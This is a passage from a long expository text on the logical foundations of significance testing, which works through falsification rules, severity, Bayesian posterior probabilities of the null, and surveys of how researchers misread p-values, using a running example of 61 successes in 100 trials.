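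Defenders of the principle usually limit it to an event that someone has singled out in advance. Nobody named the winning ticket before the draw, so its win doesn't count against the principle. In a significance test, the researcher singles out the event by choosing a test statistic. A researcher who has chosen the number of successes ignores their order, so the improbability of the exact sequence doesn't matter.

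This solves only part of the problem. Suppose a researcher announces beforehand that she will reject the null if there are exactly 55 successes. The probability of that count at a rate of 0.5 is 0.048, which is below the usual threshold. But her rule would reject the null at 55 successes and keep it at 90. The rule is absurd because no other rate makes exactly 55 successes likely. The probability is highest at a rate of 0.55, and even then it is only 0.08. Extreme counts, by contrast, become common if the rate is far from 0.5. Fisher's tests do not state the alternatives, which in Mayo and Cox's phrase "lurk in the undergrowth", but the choice of a tail area depends on some idea of how the null might be false.

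The lottery paradox also arises when there are many tests. A laboratory that tests 100 true nulls, independently and with an exact Type I error rate of 5%, has a 99.4% chance of rejecting at least one. Under Cournot's principle, the laboratory could assert before each test that this true null will not be rejected, but its 100 assertions would almost certainly not all be true. Kyburg's own response was to allow someone to accept each statement without accepting their conjunction. That is consistent, but it changes the meaning of "accept" from deductive logic, where anyone who accepts two statements must also accept their conjunction.

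### Popper's and Gillies's falsifying rules

Karl Popper, who held that scientific claims must be falsifiable, faced the same problem. No finite run of heads and tails contradicts the statement that a coin is fair, so statements about probability would fail his criterion. According to Sober, Popper's solution was to let scientists treat a hypothesis as false once they observe something it makes very improbable. Popper thought the cut-off for "very improbable" was a convention, with no objectively correct value.

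Popper also required more than a single improbable outcome. He counted a hypothesis as falsified only when scientists find a deviation from it that they can reproduce. Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, quotes his view that extremely rare occurrences are not physical effects, because they are "not reproducible at will". Under this requirement, the exact sequence of results in 100 trials can't falsify the hypothesis, because nobody will be able to produce that sequence again, whichever one occurs.

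Reproducibility also makes the "rare event" half of Fisher's disjunction much harder to believe. If the null is true, 61 or more successes occur in 1.8% of repetitions, and three independent repetitions would all reach 61 about five times in a million. Fisher, too, wanted a procedure that regularly gives significant results rather than an "isolated record". The experiment in the running example is too small to meet this condition for a moderate effect. If the true rate were 0.6, the test would reject the null only 46% of the time, and raising that to 95% would take about 320 trials.

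Mayo illustrates such a falsification with biologists' belief that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid. Stanley Prusiner, who studied kuru and related brain diseases, kept finding preparations that contained protein but no nucleic acid, and at first thought he had made a mistake. But treatments that destroy viruses and bacteria left the agent intact, and substances that destroy proteins disabled it. Researchers eventually demonstrated the agent by transmitting it to animals. It remains logically possible that some nucleic acid is involved, but Mayo argues that defending the old belief eventually became bad science, although no numerical cut-off marked when.

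Popper could not justify trusting such a rule. As Mayo points out, he denied that past success is any reason to expect a method to be reliable, so he could not justify claiming that his severe tests would probably expose a false hypothesis. He could only report that a hypothesis had survived its tests so far.

The philosopher Donald Gillies proposed a more exact falsifying rule in 1971. To falsify a hypothesis, a result must fall in a region that is improbable as a whole, and every result in that region must also be improbable compared with the most probable result. The second condition rules out several bad cases. All exact sequences are equally probable at a rate of 0.5, so none is improbable compared with another. Exactly 55 successes is 61% as probable as 50, the most probable count, but 61 successes is only 9% as probable as 50, and more extreme counts are less probable still. Gillies's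 rule would therefore allow the usual test and forbid the absurd one without using any alternative hypothesis.

But the rule fails in the case of the valet and the two urns. If 2% of the balls are white, drawing a white ball is improbable both in itself and compared with drawing any other colour. Under the rule, the hypothesis would count as falsified, even though a white ball is 20,000 times less probable from the only other urn. Spielman (1974), in *The Logic of Tests of Significance*, fairly concludes that this kind of Fisherian reasoning is far more cogent than Fisher's critics had realised, but doesn't logically support the inferences people draw with it.

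### Rejecting a consequence without rejecting the hypothesis

If rejecting a hypothesis meant concluding that it is false, rejections would have to follow the rules of logic. In *Tests of Significance Violate the Rule of Implication*, Baird (1984) considers a hypothesis H that implies another hypothesis, I. Modus tollens seems to require that any evidence sufficient to reject I also be sufficient to reject H, since H cannot be true if I is false. Baird found this principle in Popper, Hempel, Hacking and Savage, who agree on little else about statistics.

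Significance tests can reject a hypothesis without rejecting another that implies it. Suppose one coin lands heads 61 times in 100 tosses and a second lands heads exactly 50 times in 100. Let I be "the first coin is fair" and H be "both coins are fair", so H implies I. The test of I gives p = 0.035, so the researcher rejects I. The standard test of H adds up the squared distances of the two counts from 50, each measured in standard deviations. This gives 2.2² + 0² = 4.84, and two fair coins would give a sum at least that large about 9% of the time, so the researcher doesn't reject H. The researcher has therefore rejected the hypothesis that the first coin is fair but not the hypothesis that both are.

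The joint test requires a larger total departure to reject H because either coin could produce a false alarm. One could restore Baird's principle by rejecting H whenever a separate test rejects the fairness of either coin. But H would then be rejected 6.9% of the time when both coins are fair, rather than 3.5%, and a similar hypothesis about twenty fair coins would be rejected 51% of the time. A frequentist generally cannot keep both the principle and the 5% error rate.

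The puzzle rules out reading "rejected" as "improbable" as well as "false". H cannot be true without I, so H can never be more probable than I. If rejecting a hypothesis meant that it had become improbable, anyone who rejected I would again have to reject H. Frequentists who deny that rejection has anything to do with probability are at least consistent here, but they still need to explain what rejection does mean.

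### Moving the probability inside the premise

In a commentary on *The Need for Bayesian Hypothesis Testing in Psychological Science*, Perezgonzalez (2017) defends rejecting the null as an ordinary modus tollens. Wagenmakers and colleagues had extended the usual criticism of NHST to the p-value itself, using one symbol for the observed data in both premises of the argument. Perezgonzalez objects that the first premise of a modus tollens is a general rule and the second a particular case, so the symbol should mean any significant result in the first and the significant result actually observed in the second.

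His more interesting argument is that a premise can mention a probability without making the conclusion merely probable. Suppose that all red cars have at least a 95% chance of being stolen, and that a particular Lamborghini has a lower chance. It follows deductively that the Lamborghini is not red.

The argument about the Lamborghini is valid, but its second premise is about the car's chance of theft. Researchers observe only outcomes, such as a car that is still in its parking space at the end of the year. A red car has up to a 5% chance of still being there, so finding it there does not prove that its chance of theft was below 95%. Similarly, anyone who knew that the success rate was not 0.5 could reject the null by modus tollens, but the researcher knows only that there were 61 successes. Perezgonzalez thinks psychology needs Bayesian methods for testing hypotheses, as opposed to data,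 and he objects only to the charge that p-values are illogical.

Booth and Paillusson (2021), in *A Fuzzy Take on the Logical Issues of Statistical Hypothesis Testing*, accept that the first premise is false in classical logic and propose using fuzzy logic instead, where a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. They show that a form of modus tollens still holds there under suitable definitions of "not" and "if".

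In one standard version of many-valued logic, the truth value of "if A then B" is 1 minus the amount by which A is truer than B. Suppose we give the premise "if the null is true, the result will not be significant" a value of 0.965, because a true null produces a significant result 3.5% of the time. The result was significant, so "the result will not be significant" has a value of 0, and the null therefore has a value of 0.035. But the same steps give "this member of Congress is an American" a value below 0.000002. Justifying the test without also justifying the Congress argument requires another way of assigning truth values to the premises.

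McNulty (2022), in *A logical analysis of null hypothesis significance testing using popular terminology*, takes it as an axiom that one rejects the null when the p-value is below the significance level. If this axiom only defines how researchers use the word "reject", it can't be wrong, but then rejecting the null doesn't imply that it is false. Cousineau (2025), in *There are no alternative hypotheses in tests of null hypotheses*, moves further from the deductive reading by arguing that a significant result rejects the possibility that the observations are inconclusive.

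### Everyday rejections

The psychologist Jeff Miller defended the logic of hypothesis testing in *Hypothesis Testing in the Real World* (2017). He argued that people use it all the time in ordinary life, where it is simple and compelling and answers questions they care about. He thought that if researchers misunderstand it, they need better teaching rather than a different method.

The textbook chapter *The Concept of Statistical Significance in Testing Hypotheses* gives an example of this sort. A nine-year-old tells the teacher that the dog ate the homework. The teacher doesn't believe it because it would be too unusual. In an imagined survey of a million adults, only three have ever heard of a real case.

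The teacher's reasoning can be written as a test. If the child had done the homework, she would almost certainly have handed it in. She hasn't handed it in, so she probably didn't do it. This is probabilistic modus tollens, yet the teacher is very likely right. But the teacher also knows that children often skip their homework, and that those who do have nothing to hand in. Suppose instead that this child has never missed an assignment and arrives with a handful of chewed scraps in her own handwriting. A sensible teacher would now believe that a dog ate her homework, even though dogs eat homework no more often than before.

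Miller is right that such reasoning often works. Everyday cases persuade us because we already have a fair idea of what else might have happened and how common it is. A p-value contains neither piece of information, and readers of research often lack this background.

### Harold is not a typical citizen

We can also keep the premises and draw a weaker conclusion. Baldi, Corsi and Hosni do this in *A logical framework for data-driven reasoning*, using *non-monotonic logic*, in which a new premise can remove an earlier conclusion. For example, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird may conclude that Tweety flies, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Classical logic doesn't allow this, because a valid conclusion stays valid whatever premises are added.

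This logic is behind the suggestion that the man in Congress, whom Baldi, Corsi and Hosni call Harold, is not a typical American. The premise that citizens are most probably not in Congress now means that they normally aren't, so Harold's seat makes him an exception but gives no reason to deny that he is a citizen. Likewise, we would conclude that the 61 successes are not a typical sample for a rate of 0.5.

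Baldi, Corsi and Hosni also replace the choice between rejecting and not rejecting with a *degree of rejection*, a number from zero to infinity that measures how strongly some data count against a hypothesis. They impose four conditions on it:

- Logically stronger data reject a hypothesis at least as much as weaker data do.
- Data that the hypothesis implies reject it to degree zero.
- Data that contradict the hypothesis reject it to a degree above zero.
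- The degrees from separate pieces of data add up, as long as the total is finite.

Many measures satisfy these conditions, and each yields its own relation of "follows from". One of these relations corresponds closely to NHST, and another to choosing the hypothesis with the highest likelihood.

A simple measure that meets all four conditions is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability of the data under the hypothesis. Under the null rate of 0.5, each trial adds one unit of rejection whether it succeeds or fails, so any sequence of 100 trials rejects the null to degree 100. This number is informative only when we compare it with the degrees for other rates. We can always make this comparison because the framework assumes that the hypotheses under consideration are mutually exclusive and that one of them is true.

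The weaker conclusion, that the sample is atypical for a rate of 0.5, is safe because it is compatible with both possibilities in Fisher's disjunction. Either the rate is not 0.5, or it is 0.5 and the sample is unusual. Researchers need more than this conclusion to determine which of these happened.

### Rejection as a decision with a known error rate

Neyman and Pearson avoided the problem by treating rejection as a decision, justified by a mathematical result about the rule that produces it. In the running example, the rule's Type I error rate of 3.5% follows deductively from the assumptions, without Cournot's principle or a prior. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, call this the behavioristic rationale, on which we may follow such a rule because it will rarely lead us into error.

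Imre Lakatos, a follower of Popper, noticed that this was the rule Popper's philosophy needed. In a footnote that Mayo found, he wrote that the Neyman–Pearson approach "rests completely on methodological falsificationism", meaning that scientists agree to treat certain outcomes as falsifying a hypothesis, though no outcome logically does so. Neyman and Pearson, unlike Popper, could say how often following this agreement would lead to error.

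A low Type I error rate is not enough by itself. Rejecting the null whenever a twenty-sided die lands on 20 has a Type I error rate of only 5%, but it also rejects false nulls just 5% of the time, however false they are. Neyman and Pearson can exclude the die because they also require power. The usual test on 100 trials rejects the null 46% of the time if the true success rate is 0.6, and 98% of the time if it is 0.7. Requiring power is an advance on probabilistic modus tollens, which cannot distinguish the test from the die.

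Booth and Paillusson doubt that adding a rival hypothesis repairs the logic. The ratio of two likelihoods also varies from sample to sample, so anyone who decides by it still has to ask how often it will mislead. They are right that the falsity of the null never follows deductively from the data. But Neyman and Pearson did not need it to, since they claimed only to control how often their decisions would be wrong.

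Long-run error rates matter directly to a factory that inspects thousands of batches, but a scientist who has run one experiment usually wants to know what that experiment shows. The rule gives the same decision at 61 successes and at 90, and a low error rate over many repetitions doesn't obviously imply anything about this sample. Mayo and Spanos try to explain how error rates can bear on what one experiment shows.

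### How severely has the claim been tested?

Mayo and Spanos give the example of a student who gets a very high score on a hard exam. Students who haven't mastered the material almost never score so high. The behavioristic rationale for inferring that she has mastered it is that people who always draw this inference will seldom be wrong. Mayo and Spanos think this misses the main reason, which is what the score indicates about this student. If she had not mastered the material, she would very probably have scored lower.

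They therefore say that a claim has passed a severe test when the data agree with it and the test would very probably have given a result that agrees less well if the claim were false. *Severity* is that probability. It depends on the test, the data and the claim, so a single experiment can test one claim severely and another hardly at all.

To apply this to the 61 successes, start with the claim that the success rate is above 0.5. The data agree with it, since 61% is above 50%. If the claim is false, the rate is 0.5 or lower. Results that agree less well with the claim are those with 60 successes or fewer. At a rate of exactly 0.5 the probability of such a result is

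P(60 or fewer successes | rate = 0.5) = 1 − 0.0176 = 0.982

At any lower rate it is higher still. So if the claim were false, the probability of a less favourable result would have been at least 0.98. (The calculation uses only the upper tail because the claim has a direction. Mayo and Spanos treat a two-sided test as a pair of one-sided ones.)

The same steps work for stronger claims. For "the rate is above 0.55", one calculates the probability of 60 or fewer successes at a rate of 0.55, and likewise for higher rates.

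| Claim about the success rate | Rate used in the calculation | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| above 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| above 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| above 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.17 |

These figures count only results less favourable than 61. Mayo and Spanos's formula for continuous measurements also includes the observed result, which makes no difference there but does with counts. Including 61 would raise the first three figures to 0.99, 0.90 and 0.62.

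A researcher may thus infer with high severity that the rate is above 0.5, and with somewhat lower severity that it is above 0.55. The data give no good evidence that it is above 0.6, even though the observed rate was 0.61, because a result of 61 or higher would occur 46% of the time if the rate were exactly 0.6. Neither a plain "reject" nor the p-value of 0.035 alone shows how much the support for these three claims differs.

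Severity also corrects the common mistake of taking a given p-value as stronger evidence when it comes from a larger sample. Mayo and Spanos consider a test of whether a mean is above 12, in which the observations have a standard deviation of 2 and the sample mean is always 1.96 standard errors above 12. The severity for the claim that the mean is above 12.2 is 0.93 with 25 observations, 0.83 with 100, and only 0.48 with 400. With a very large sample, even a trivial departure from the null will produce a significant result, so the result is poor evidence of a larger one.

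The assessment depends on how the researcher obtained the data. Suppose she measured twenty independent outcomes, all with a true rate of 0.5, and reported only the one with the most successes. The chance that the best of them would have 60 or fewer successes is about 0.70, so the severity for "this rate is above 0.5" falls from 0.98 to 0.70. For this reason, Mayo wants researchers to check for selective reporting and failed assumptions before they interpret a p-value.

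Mayo and Spanos's first condition matters more than it may seem to. A roll of 20 on the die would satisfy the second, because the die would have given some other number 95% of the time if the null were true. The roll fails the first condition because it agrees no better with a rate above 0.5 than with a rate of 0.5. The white ball from the valet's urn also fails it, because the ball doesn't agree with the hypothesis that almost no balls are white. Anyone who uses severity therefore needs a sensible measure of agreement between data and claims, which requires knowing what the alternatives are.

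For Mayo and Spanos, 0.87 measures how well the test has probed the claim that the rate is above 0.55. They reject reading it as the probability that the claim is true, and they never assign the claim a prior. Widaman warns against reading "very unlikely" as a probability of the null for the same reason. When a claim passes with low severity, Mayo and Spanos hold that there is no good evidence for it, which is different from evidence that it is false.

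### A well-tested claim can still be improbable

The philosopher Colin Howson thought that cases with low base rates refuted this. Dethier (2025), in *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, sets out his example. One person in a thousand has a disease, and a test for it is wrong 5% of the time, both for people who have the disease and for people who don't. Someone picked at random tests positive. The claim that this person has the disease has passed with a severity of 0.95, because a healthy person would have tested negative 95% of the time. But by Bayes' theorem, the claim's probability is about 2%. Howson concluded that the rules of classical testing are "demonstrably unsound", since anyone who infers disease from a positive result here will be wrong nearly all the time.

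Mayo replied that frequentists don't recommend a significance test in this situation. They developed their tests for hypotheses with no known frequency, such as most scientific ones. If a person is drawn at random from a population in which the frequency of the disease is known, frequentists can use Bayes' theorem like anyone else. Dethier thinks she is clearly right. Fisher distinguished problems in which the data allow Bayes' theorem from those that call for a significance test. Standard textbooks reserve statistical tests for hypotheses about a population or the process that generates the data, not about one person drawn from it.

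Howson had anticipated this reply and called it irrelevant, because the example meets the conditions for a severe test whatever domain such tests are meant for. Dethier compares Howson's objection to calling first-order logic unsound because it gives bad results when applied to strings of symbols that aren't sentences. Anyone who defends the tests against the charge of fallacy in this way also concedes that severity alone is a bad guide to belief when base rates are known and low.

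Mayo has another reply that concedes less. A post on her blog, *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* (2014), discusses Isaac, a student with very high test results from Fewready Town, where only one high-school student in a thousand is ready for college. Her critics give Isaac a prior of 0.001 and conclude that he is probably not ready. Mayo calls this "fallacious probabilistic instantiation". She argues that the chance of drawing a ready student at random is 0.001, but it doesn't follow that Isaac, the student drawn, has that probability of being ready.

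For a strict frequentist this is correct, since Isaac is either ready or not. But a college still has to decide whom to admit. Suppose its exam has the same error rates as Howson's medical test, and it admits every student from Fewready Town who passes. About 98% of those it admits will be unready. This is the error rate Howson is asking about, and it is a long-run frequency of the kind frequentists accept, which requires no probability for Isaac. Severity concerns a different error rate, the 5% of unready students taking the exam whom the college would wrongly admit.

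The philosopher Peter Achinstein raised a version of the objection that doesn't accuse anyone of a fallacy. He argued that evidence should give us a good reason to believe a hypothesis, and that passing a severe test isn't a good enough reason if the hypothesis remains improbable. Dethier answers that Achinstein assumes, mostly without argument, that posterior probabilities are what we care about when we evaluate hypotheses. But Dethier also expects Mayo's positive case to persuade only those who already sympathise with classical statistics. For the 61 successes, there is no register of success rates like the register of disease, so Mayo's first reply applies and the severity of 0.98 stands. Someone deciding whether to bet on a rate above 0.5 still needs a prior.

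## How probable is the null hypothesis after a significant result?

To calculate the probability of the null hypothesis from a p-value, a researcher also needs the null's prior probability and the probability of the result if the null is false. For most scientific hypotheses, both are matters of judgement, but in medical screening doctors can get both by counting patients.

### A screening test for schizophrenia

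Cohen supposes that 2% of adults have schizophrenia. A screening test correctly identifies 95% of the people who have it and 97% of the people who don't. The null hypothesis is that the person being tested does not have schizophrenia. If the null is true, the probability of a positive result is 0.03, so a researcher working at the 0.05 level who saw one would reject the null.

By Bayes' theorem, the probability that this person does not have schizophrenia is

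(0.98 × 0.03) / (0.98 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 0.95) = 0.0294 / 0.0484 = 0.607

Out of 1,000 adults, about 48 will test positive, and about 29 of those 48 will be healthy.

Before the test, the odds were 49 to 1 that the person was healthy. A positive result is about 32 times as probable for someone with schizophrenia as for someone without it (0.95 divided by 0.03), so it cuts the odds to about 1.5 to 1. The result is strong evidence of schizophrenia, but the initial odds were so high that the person is still probably healthy.

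The test's 95% detection rate matters as much as the base rate. If the test identified only 3% of people with schizophrenia, a positive result would be uninformative, and the odds would stay at 49 to 1.

### The null's probability after significance

The same arithmetic works for a significance test. Write α for the significance level and π for the prior probability of the null, and imagine a long series of studies. The null is true in a share π of them, and a fraction α of those studies give a significant result. The null is false in the remaining share, 1 − π, and the fraction of those that give a significant result is the power. (If the real effects differ in size, this is the average power.) So among all the significant results, the proportion in which the null is true is

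P(H0 | significant) = απ / [απ + power × (1 − π)]

| Prior probability of the null | Power | After significance at the 0.05 level | After significance at the 0.005 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

With even prior odds and a power of 0.8, the null has a probability of 0.06 after a result significant at the 0.05 level, so mistaking the significance level for the probability of the null would lead to only a small error. If the null has a prior probability of 0.9 and the power is 0.2, its probability after such a result is still 0.69, and the same mistake would lead to a very large error.

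A significant result multiplies the odds against the null hypothesis by the test's power divided by its significance level, α. When α is 0.05, this factor is 16 if the power is 0.8, but only 4 if the power is 0.2. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016) propose in *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* that researchers use this ratio when they plan a study, because it compares correct rejections with incorrect ones.

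Schad and Vasishth (2019), in *The posterior probability of a null hypothesis given a statistically significant result*, give the null a prior probability of about 0.9. They base this on an estimate by Benjamin and colleagues, drawn from prediction markets and replication studies, that the odds of a real effect in a psychology experiment may be only about 1 to 10. To allow for uncertainty about this prior, they draw 100,000 values from a distribution that lies mostly between 0.83 and 0.97 and apply the formula to each.

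When power was 10%, which they say is not uncommon in psycholinguistics, the null hypothesis still had a probability of roughly 70% to 90% after a significant result at the 0.05 level. When power was about 90%, the range was 20% to 60%. The null became clearly improbable, at 2% to 13%, only when they combined high power with a significance level of 0.005.

Schad and Vasishth's conclusion that significance testing makes sense only when power is high is too strong, because it depends on their sceptical prior. When they centred the null's prior probability on 0.5, a significant result at the 0.05 level from a high-powered study left the null with a probability of 2% to 10%. Even at low power, a significant result at the 0.005 level brought it below about 6%. With low priors, the null ended up improbable in every case, but as they point out, the researcher already thought it improbable before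 the test.

Their comparison of levels holds power fixed, but keeping power at 0.8 while moving from the 0.05 level to the 0.005 level takes about 70% more observations. A researcher limited to 100 trials would need at least 65 successes, or at most 35, to reject a rate of 0.5 at the stricter level. If the true rate is 0.6, her power falls from 46% to 18%. But a rejection at the stricter level gives her better reason to doubt the null. If the null has a prior probability of 0.9 and the only alternative is a rate of 0.6, the null's probability after a rejection is 0.15, compared with 0.41 at the 0.05 level.

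Replication also helps, and Schad and Vasishth added it as a factor in the version they published in 2022. Suppose the null has a prior probability of 0.9 and the power is 0.2. One significant result at the 0.05 level lowers the null's probability to 0.69, and a second, independent one lowers it to 0.36. Two significant results from these weak studies lower it exactly as much as one from a study with a power of 0.8. This assumes that the researcher ran only two studies, and didn't select the two significant results from ten.

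### "p below 0.05" and "p = 0.035" are different evidence

The formula gives the probability of the null for someone who knows only that the result was significant. The researcher with 61 successes also knows the exact count, which can strongly favour the null.

The table below assumes even prior odds between the null and one alternative rate. The middle column applies when we know only that the count was 61 or more, or 39 or fewer, and the last column applies when we know the exact count.

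| Success rate if the null is false | Null's probability after "significant" | Null's probability after "61 successes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.91 |

If the rate is 0.75, a significant result is almost certain, so learning only that the result is significant gives strong evidence against the null. But most significant results at that rate would be counts in the seventies. Exactly 61 successes is ten times as probable at a rate of 0.5 as at 0.75, so someone who knows the count should favour the null.

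Berger and Sellke (1987), in *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, compare calculating a p-value to misreading a scale that sometimes sticks at 100 and flashes a light when it does. If the light flashes, the true weight is above 100, possibly far above it. If it doesn't, a reading of 100 means that the weight is 100. If heavier objects are stronger evidence against the null, a stuck scale is stronger evidence than a normal reading of 100. Someone who calculates a p-value has a normal reading but treats it as though the scale had stuck. The statistician Harold Jeffreys had similarly complained that a p-value counts against a hypothesis because "it has not predicted something that has not happened".

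Berger and Sellke also describe a person for whom the probability of the null is close to the p-value, as the common misreading assumes. This person gives the null even odds, has very little idea how large the effect would be if there were one, and learns only that the result was at least as extreme as some value. Anyone who has seen the data knows the actual result, so the description does not fit them.

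The difference also appears in long-run frequencies, which a frequentist can accept. In *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001) imagine a long series of drug trials in which half the drugs have a negligible effect. The share of these drugs could be as low as about 5% among all trials with p below 0.05, but it is at least 23%, and typically nearer 50%, among trials with p close to 0.05.

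P-values just under 0.05 are not very common even when a drug works. If the null hypothesis is true, p falls between 0.04 and 0.05 in 1% of trials. If the drug works, the proportion depends on the sizes of the effect and the trial, but it never exceeds about 3.7%. In a very powerful trial it is below 1%, because nearly all the p-values are much smaller. A p-value in this range is therefore at most about 3.7 times as likely if the drug works as if the null hypothesis is true.

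### How low can the null's probability go?

Researchers usually can't say how often a result like theirs would occur if the null were false. But they can find the alternative least favorable to the null, which gives a lower limit on the null's probability. The limits below assume even prior odds.

For 61 successes in 100 trials, the alternative that fits best is a rate of exactly 0.61. The data are 11.5 times as probable at that rate as at 0.5:

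(0.61^61 × 0.39^39) / 0.5^100 = 11.5

The probability of the null is then 1 / (1 + 11.5), or 0.08. No other assumption about the alternative can make it lower, because a mixture of rates gives the data an average of their probabilities under each rate, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. Berger and Sellke credit this kind of limit to Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963). The limit assumes nothing about the alternative, but only someone who chooses 0.61 as the alternative after seeing the data can reach it, and that choice is suspect because it is made to fit the data.

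Berger and Sellke therefore prefer to restrict the alternatives. One restriction is that rates equally far above and below 0.5, such as 0.61 and 0.39, must be equally plausible before the data are seen. This puts half the alternative's probability on rates that fit these data very badly, and raises the limit to 0.15. If the alternative also must not favour rates far from 0.5 over nearer ones, the limit rises to 0.21.

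Symmetry is a fair requirement for someone with no idea which way an effect would go, but not for a researcher whose theory predicted a high rate. If she puts all the alternative's probability on rates above 0.5, still without favouring those further from 0.5, her limit is 0.12.

Sellke and colleagues found a limit that depends only on the p-value. If the null is true and the test statistic is continuous, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so p has a constant density of 1. If the null is false, small p-values should be more common. A simple family of curves with this property has the density

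f(p) = ξ p^(ξ − 1), with ξ between 0 and 1

Smaller values of ξ (the Greek letter xi) concentrate more of the probability near zero. To favour the alternative as much as possible, one chooses the ξ that makes this density highest at the observed p. Calculus gives ξ = −1 / ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the density there is 1 / (−e p ln p). The probability of the data under the null, divided by their probability under the alternative, is therefore at least

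−e p ln p

as long as p is below 1/e, or about 0.37. *From p-Values to Posterior Probabilities of Hypothesis* (2022) notes that Vovk had proposed this formula in 1993.

For p = 0.0352, the formula gives 0.32. With even prior odds, the probability of the null is therefore at least 0.32 / 1.32, or about 0.24. This minimum is 0.29 for p = 0.05, 0.11 for p = 0.01 and 0.018 for p = 0.001.

Sellke and colleagues show that the limit also holds for many alternatives outside this family, roughly those under which the p-values concentrate more and more towards zero. For continuous measurements, the formula also closely matches the limit for alternatives that are symmetric and give distant values no more weight than near ones. At p = 0.05, the formula gives a ratio of 0.407, and the limit for these alternatives is 0.408.

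The formula gave 0.24, rather than the 0.21 from the direct calculation above, because counts are not continuous. A continuous measurement as far from its expected value as the 61 successes (2.2 standard deviations) would have a p-value of 0.028, and the formula would then also give 0.21. For these data, 0.24 is therefore an approximation that slightly favours the null.

| What the alternative may be | Lowest probability of the null after 61 successes |
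|---|---|
| Any rate, even one chosen to fit the data | 0.08 |
| Only rates above 0.5, not favouring distant ones | 0.12 |
| Symmetric around 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Symmetric, not favouring distant rates | 0.21 |
| The −e p ln p formula | 0.24 |

All these figures are well above 0.035. They are also lower limits. A researcher who spreads the alternative over a wide range of rates before seeing the data will usually get a higher probability for the null. *Consider avoiding the .05 significance level* (2016) reports that, with one standard prior, the null is more probable than not after a result at p = 0.05 once there are about 100 trials.

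These lower limits depend on the prior probability of the null. If the prior is 0.9, the null's posterior probability is at least 0.44 with the best-fitting alternative and at least 0.74 with the formula. For the formula to give a probability as low as the p-value, a researcher would have to start by giving the null only a 10% chance. Berger and Sellke doubt that anyone would be impressed by a colleague who reported rejecting a null because its probability had fallen from 0.1 to 0.05.

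### Does anyone believe in an exact null?

All these calculations give a substantial prior probability to a rate of exactly 0.5. Cohen thought that a hypothesis of exactly no effect is always false. If he is right, giving it a prior probability of one half makes little sense.

*Testing Precise Hypotheses* (Berger and Delampady, 1987) replies that an exact null usually stands for a narrow range. Berger and Delampady write that vitamin C surely has some effect on colds, but the effect may be minuscule, and a scientist can reasonably assign some probability to the effect being negligible. They show that treating the range as a single point is accurate enough if the range extends at most about a quarter of a standard error on either side. In the running example the standard error is 0.05, so "the rate is 0.5" can stand for "the rate is between 0.4875 and 0.5125".

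This reply is good for experiments of moderate size. With a million trials, the standard error would be 0.0005, and the point hypothesis could represent only a range of about 0.000125 on either side. The researcher would then have to work with the range itself.

The size of the gap between p-values and posterior probabilities depends on the kind of hypothesis being tested. Suppose the question is whether a new treatment is better or worse than the old one, and nobody thinks an almost exact tie especially likely. The null hypothesis then covers half of the possible values, and Berger and Delampady acknowledge that p-values and posterior probabilities are often similar in such one-sided tests. The large gap arises when researchers take seriously the possibility that there is no effect worth mentioning, as they do in many drug trials and in experiments on telepathy.

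### Is the p-value a rough guide?

Even if a p-value isn't the probability of the null hypothesis, it might still help us judge which of two null hypotheses is less probable.

Trafimow and Rice (2009) used a simulation to test how closely the p-value is related to the posterior probability of the null hypothesis. They repeatedly calculated the posterior from independent random values for the prior, the probability of the data under the null and the probability of the data under the alternative. The correlation between the p-value and the posterior was about 0.38, so differences in p accounted for only about 14% of the variation in the posterior. They concluded that significance tests have little value.

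Defenders of the p-value answer that the simulation is unrealistic because scientists choose their hypotheses with some knowledge of the field, so nulls that were doubtful beforehand tend to produce small p-values. If the simulation includes a correlation of 0.5 between the prior and the p-value, the correlation between the p-value and the posterior rises to about 0.63. Well-designed experiments should also produce data that are probable under one hypothesis and improbable under the other, which strengthens that correlation further.

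The defenders are right that independent random draws are a poor model of science. But some of the improvement in how well the p-value predicts the posterior comes from the prior rather than the test. If small p-values tend to occur when the null was already doubtful, the p-value will predict the posterior partly because it is correlated with the prior, and a reader who knows the field already has that information.

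A correlation also measures only whether two quantities rise and fall together. In one version of the simulation with independent draws, the average posterior probability of the null was about 0.39 for results with p = 0.05. A reader could therefore rank results by p-value and still be badly wrong about how probable each null is.

The p-value is a reasonable guide to which of several similar experiments gave the strongest evidence. If the prior, the alternative and the number of trials are the same, 65 successes is better evidence for a rate of 0.6 than 61 successes, and its p-value is lower. Across studies of different sizes this ranking can fail, and the p-value is a poor guide to whether any one null is improbable. Using one fixed prior for the effect and even odds on the null, Berger and Sellke calculate that a result with p = 0.05 leaves the null with a probability of 0.33 after five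 observations, 0.60 after 100 and 0.82 after 1,000.

### How researchers read a significant result

Most people in the surveys think they can use the p-value to state the probability of a hypothesis, or even to establish whether it is true, rather than as a rough guide.

Of Oakes's 70 academic psychologists, 68 accepted at least one of six false statements, which covered several different mistakes. Cohen writes that all 68 confused the p-value with the probability of the null, which overstates how common that particular error was. Lytsy and colleagues report that three of the six statements were popular, each accepted by between 60% and 86% of the psychologists. Cohen reports that 42 of the 70 accepted the statement about replication, which was that if the experiment were repeated many times, 99% of the repetitions would be significant.

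Falk and Greenbaum asked their students in Israel a more direct question, described in *Significance Tests Die Hard* (1995) and in the review by Lytsy and colleagues. They asked whether a result significant at a level fixed in advance proved the null false, proved the alternative true, showed that the null was improbable, showed that the alternative was probable, or did none of these. Few chose "none of these", the correct answer. The students who chose "improbable" made a smaller mistake than those who chose "proved", since the null may well be improbable after a significant result, but the test alone does not show that it is.

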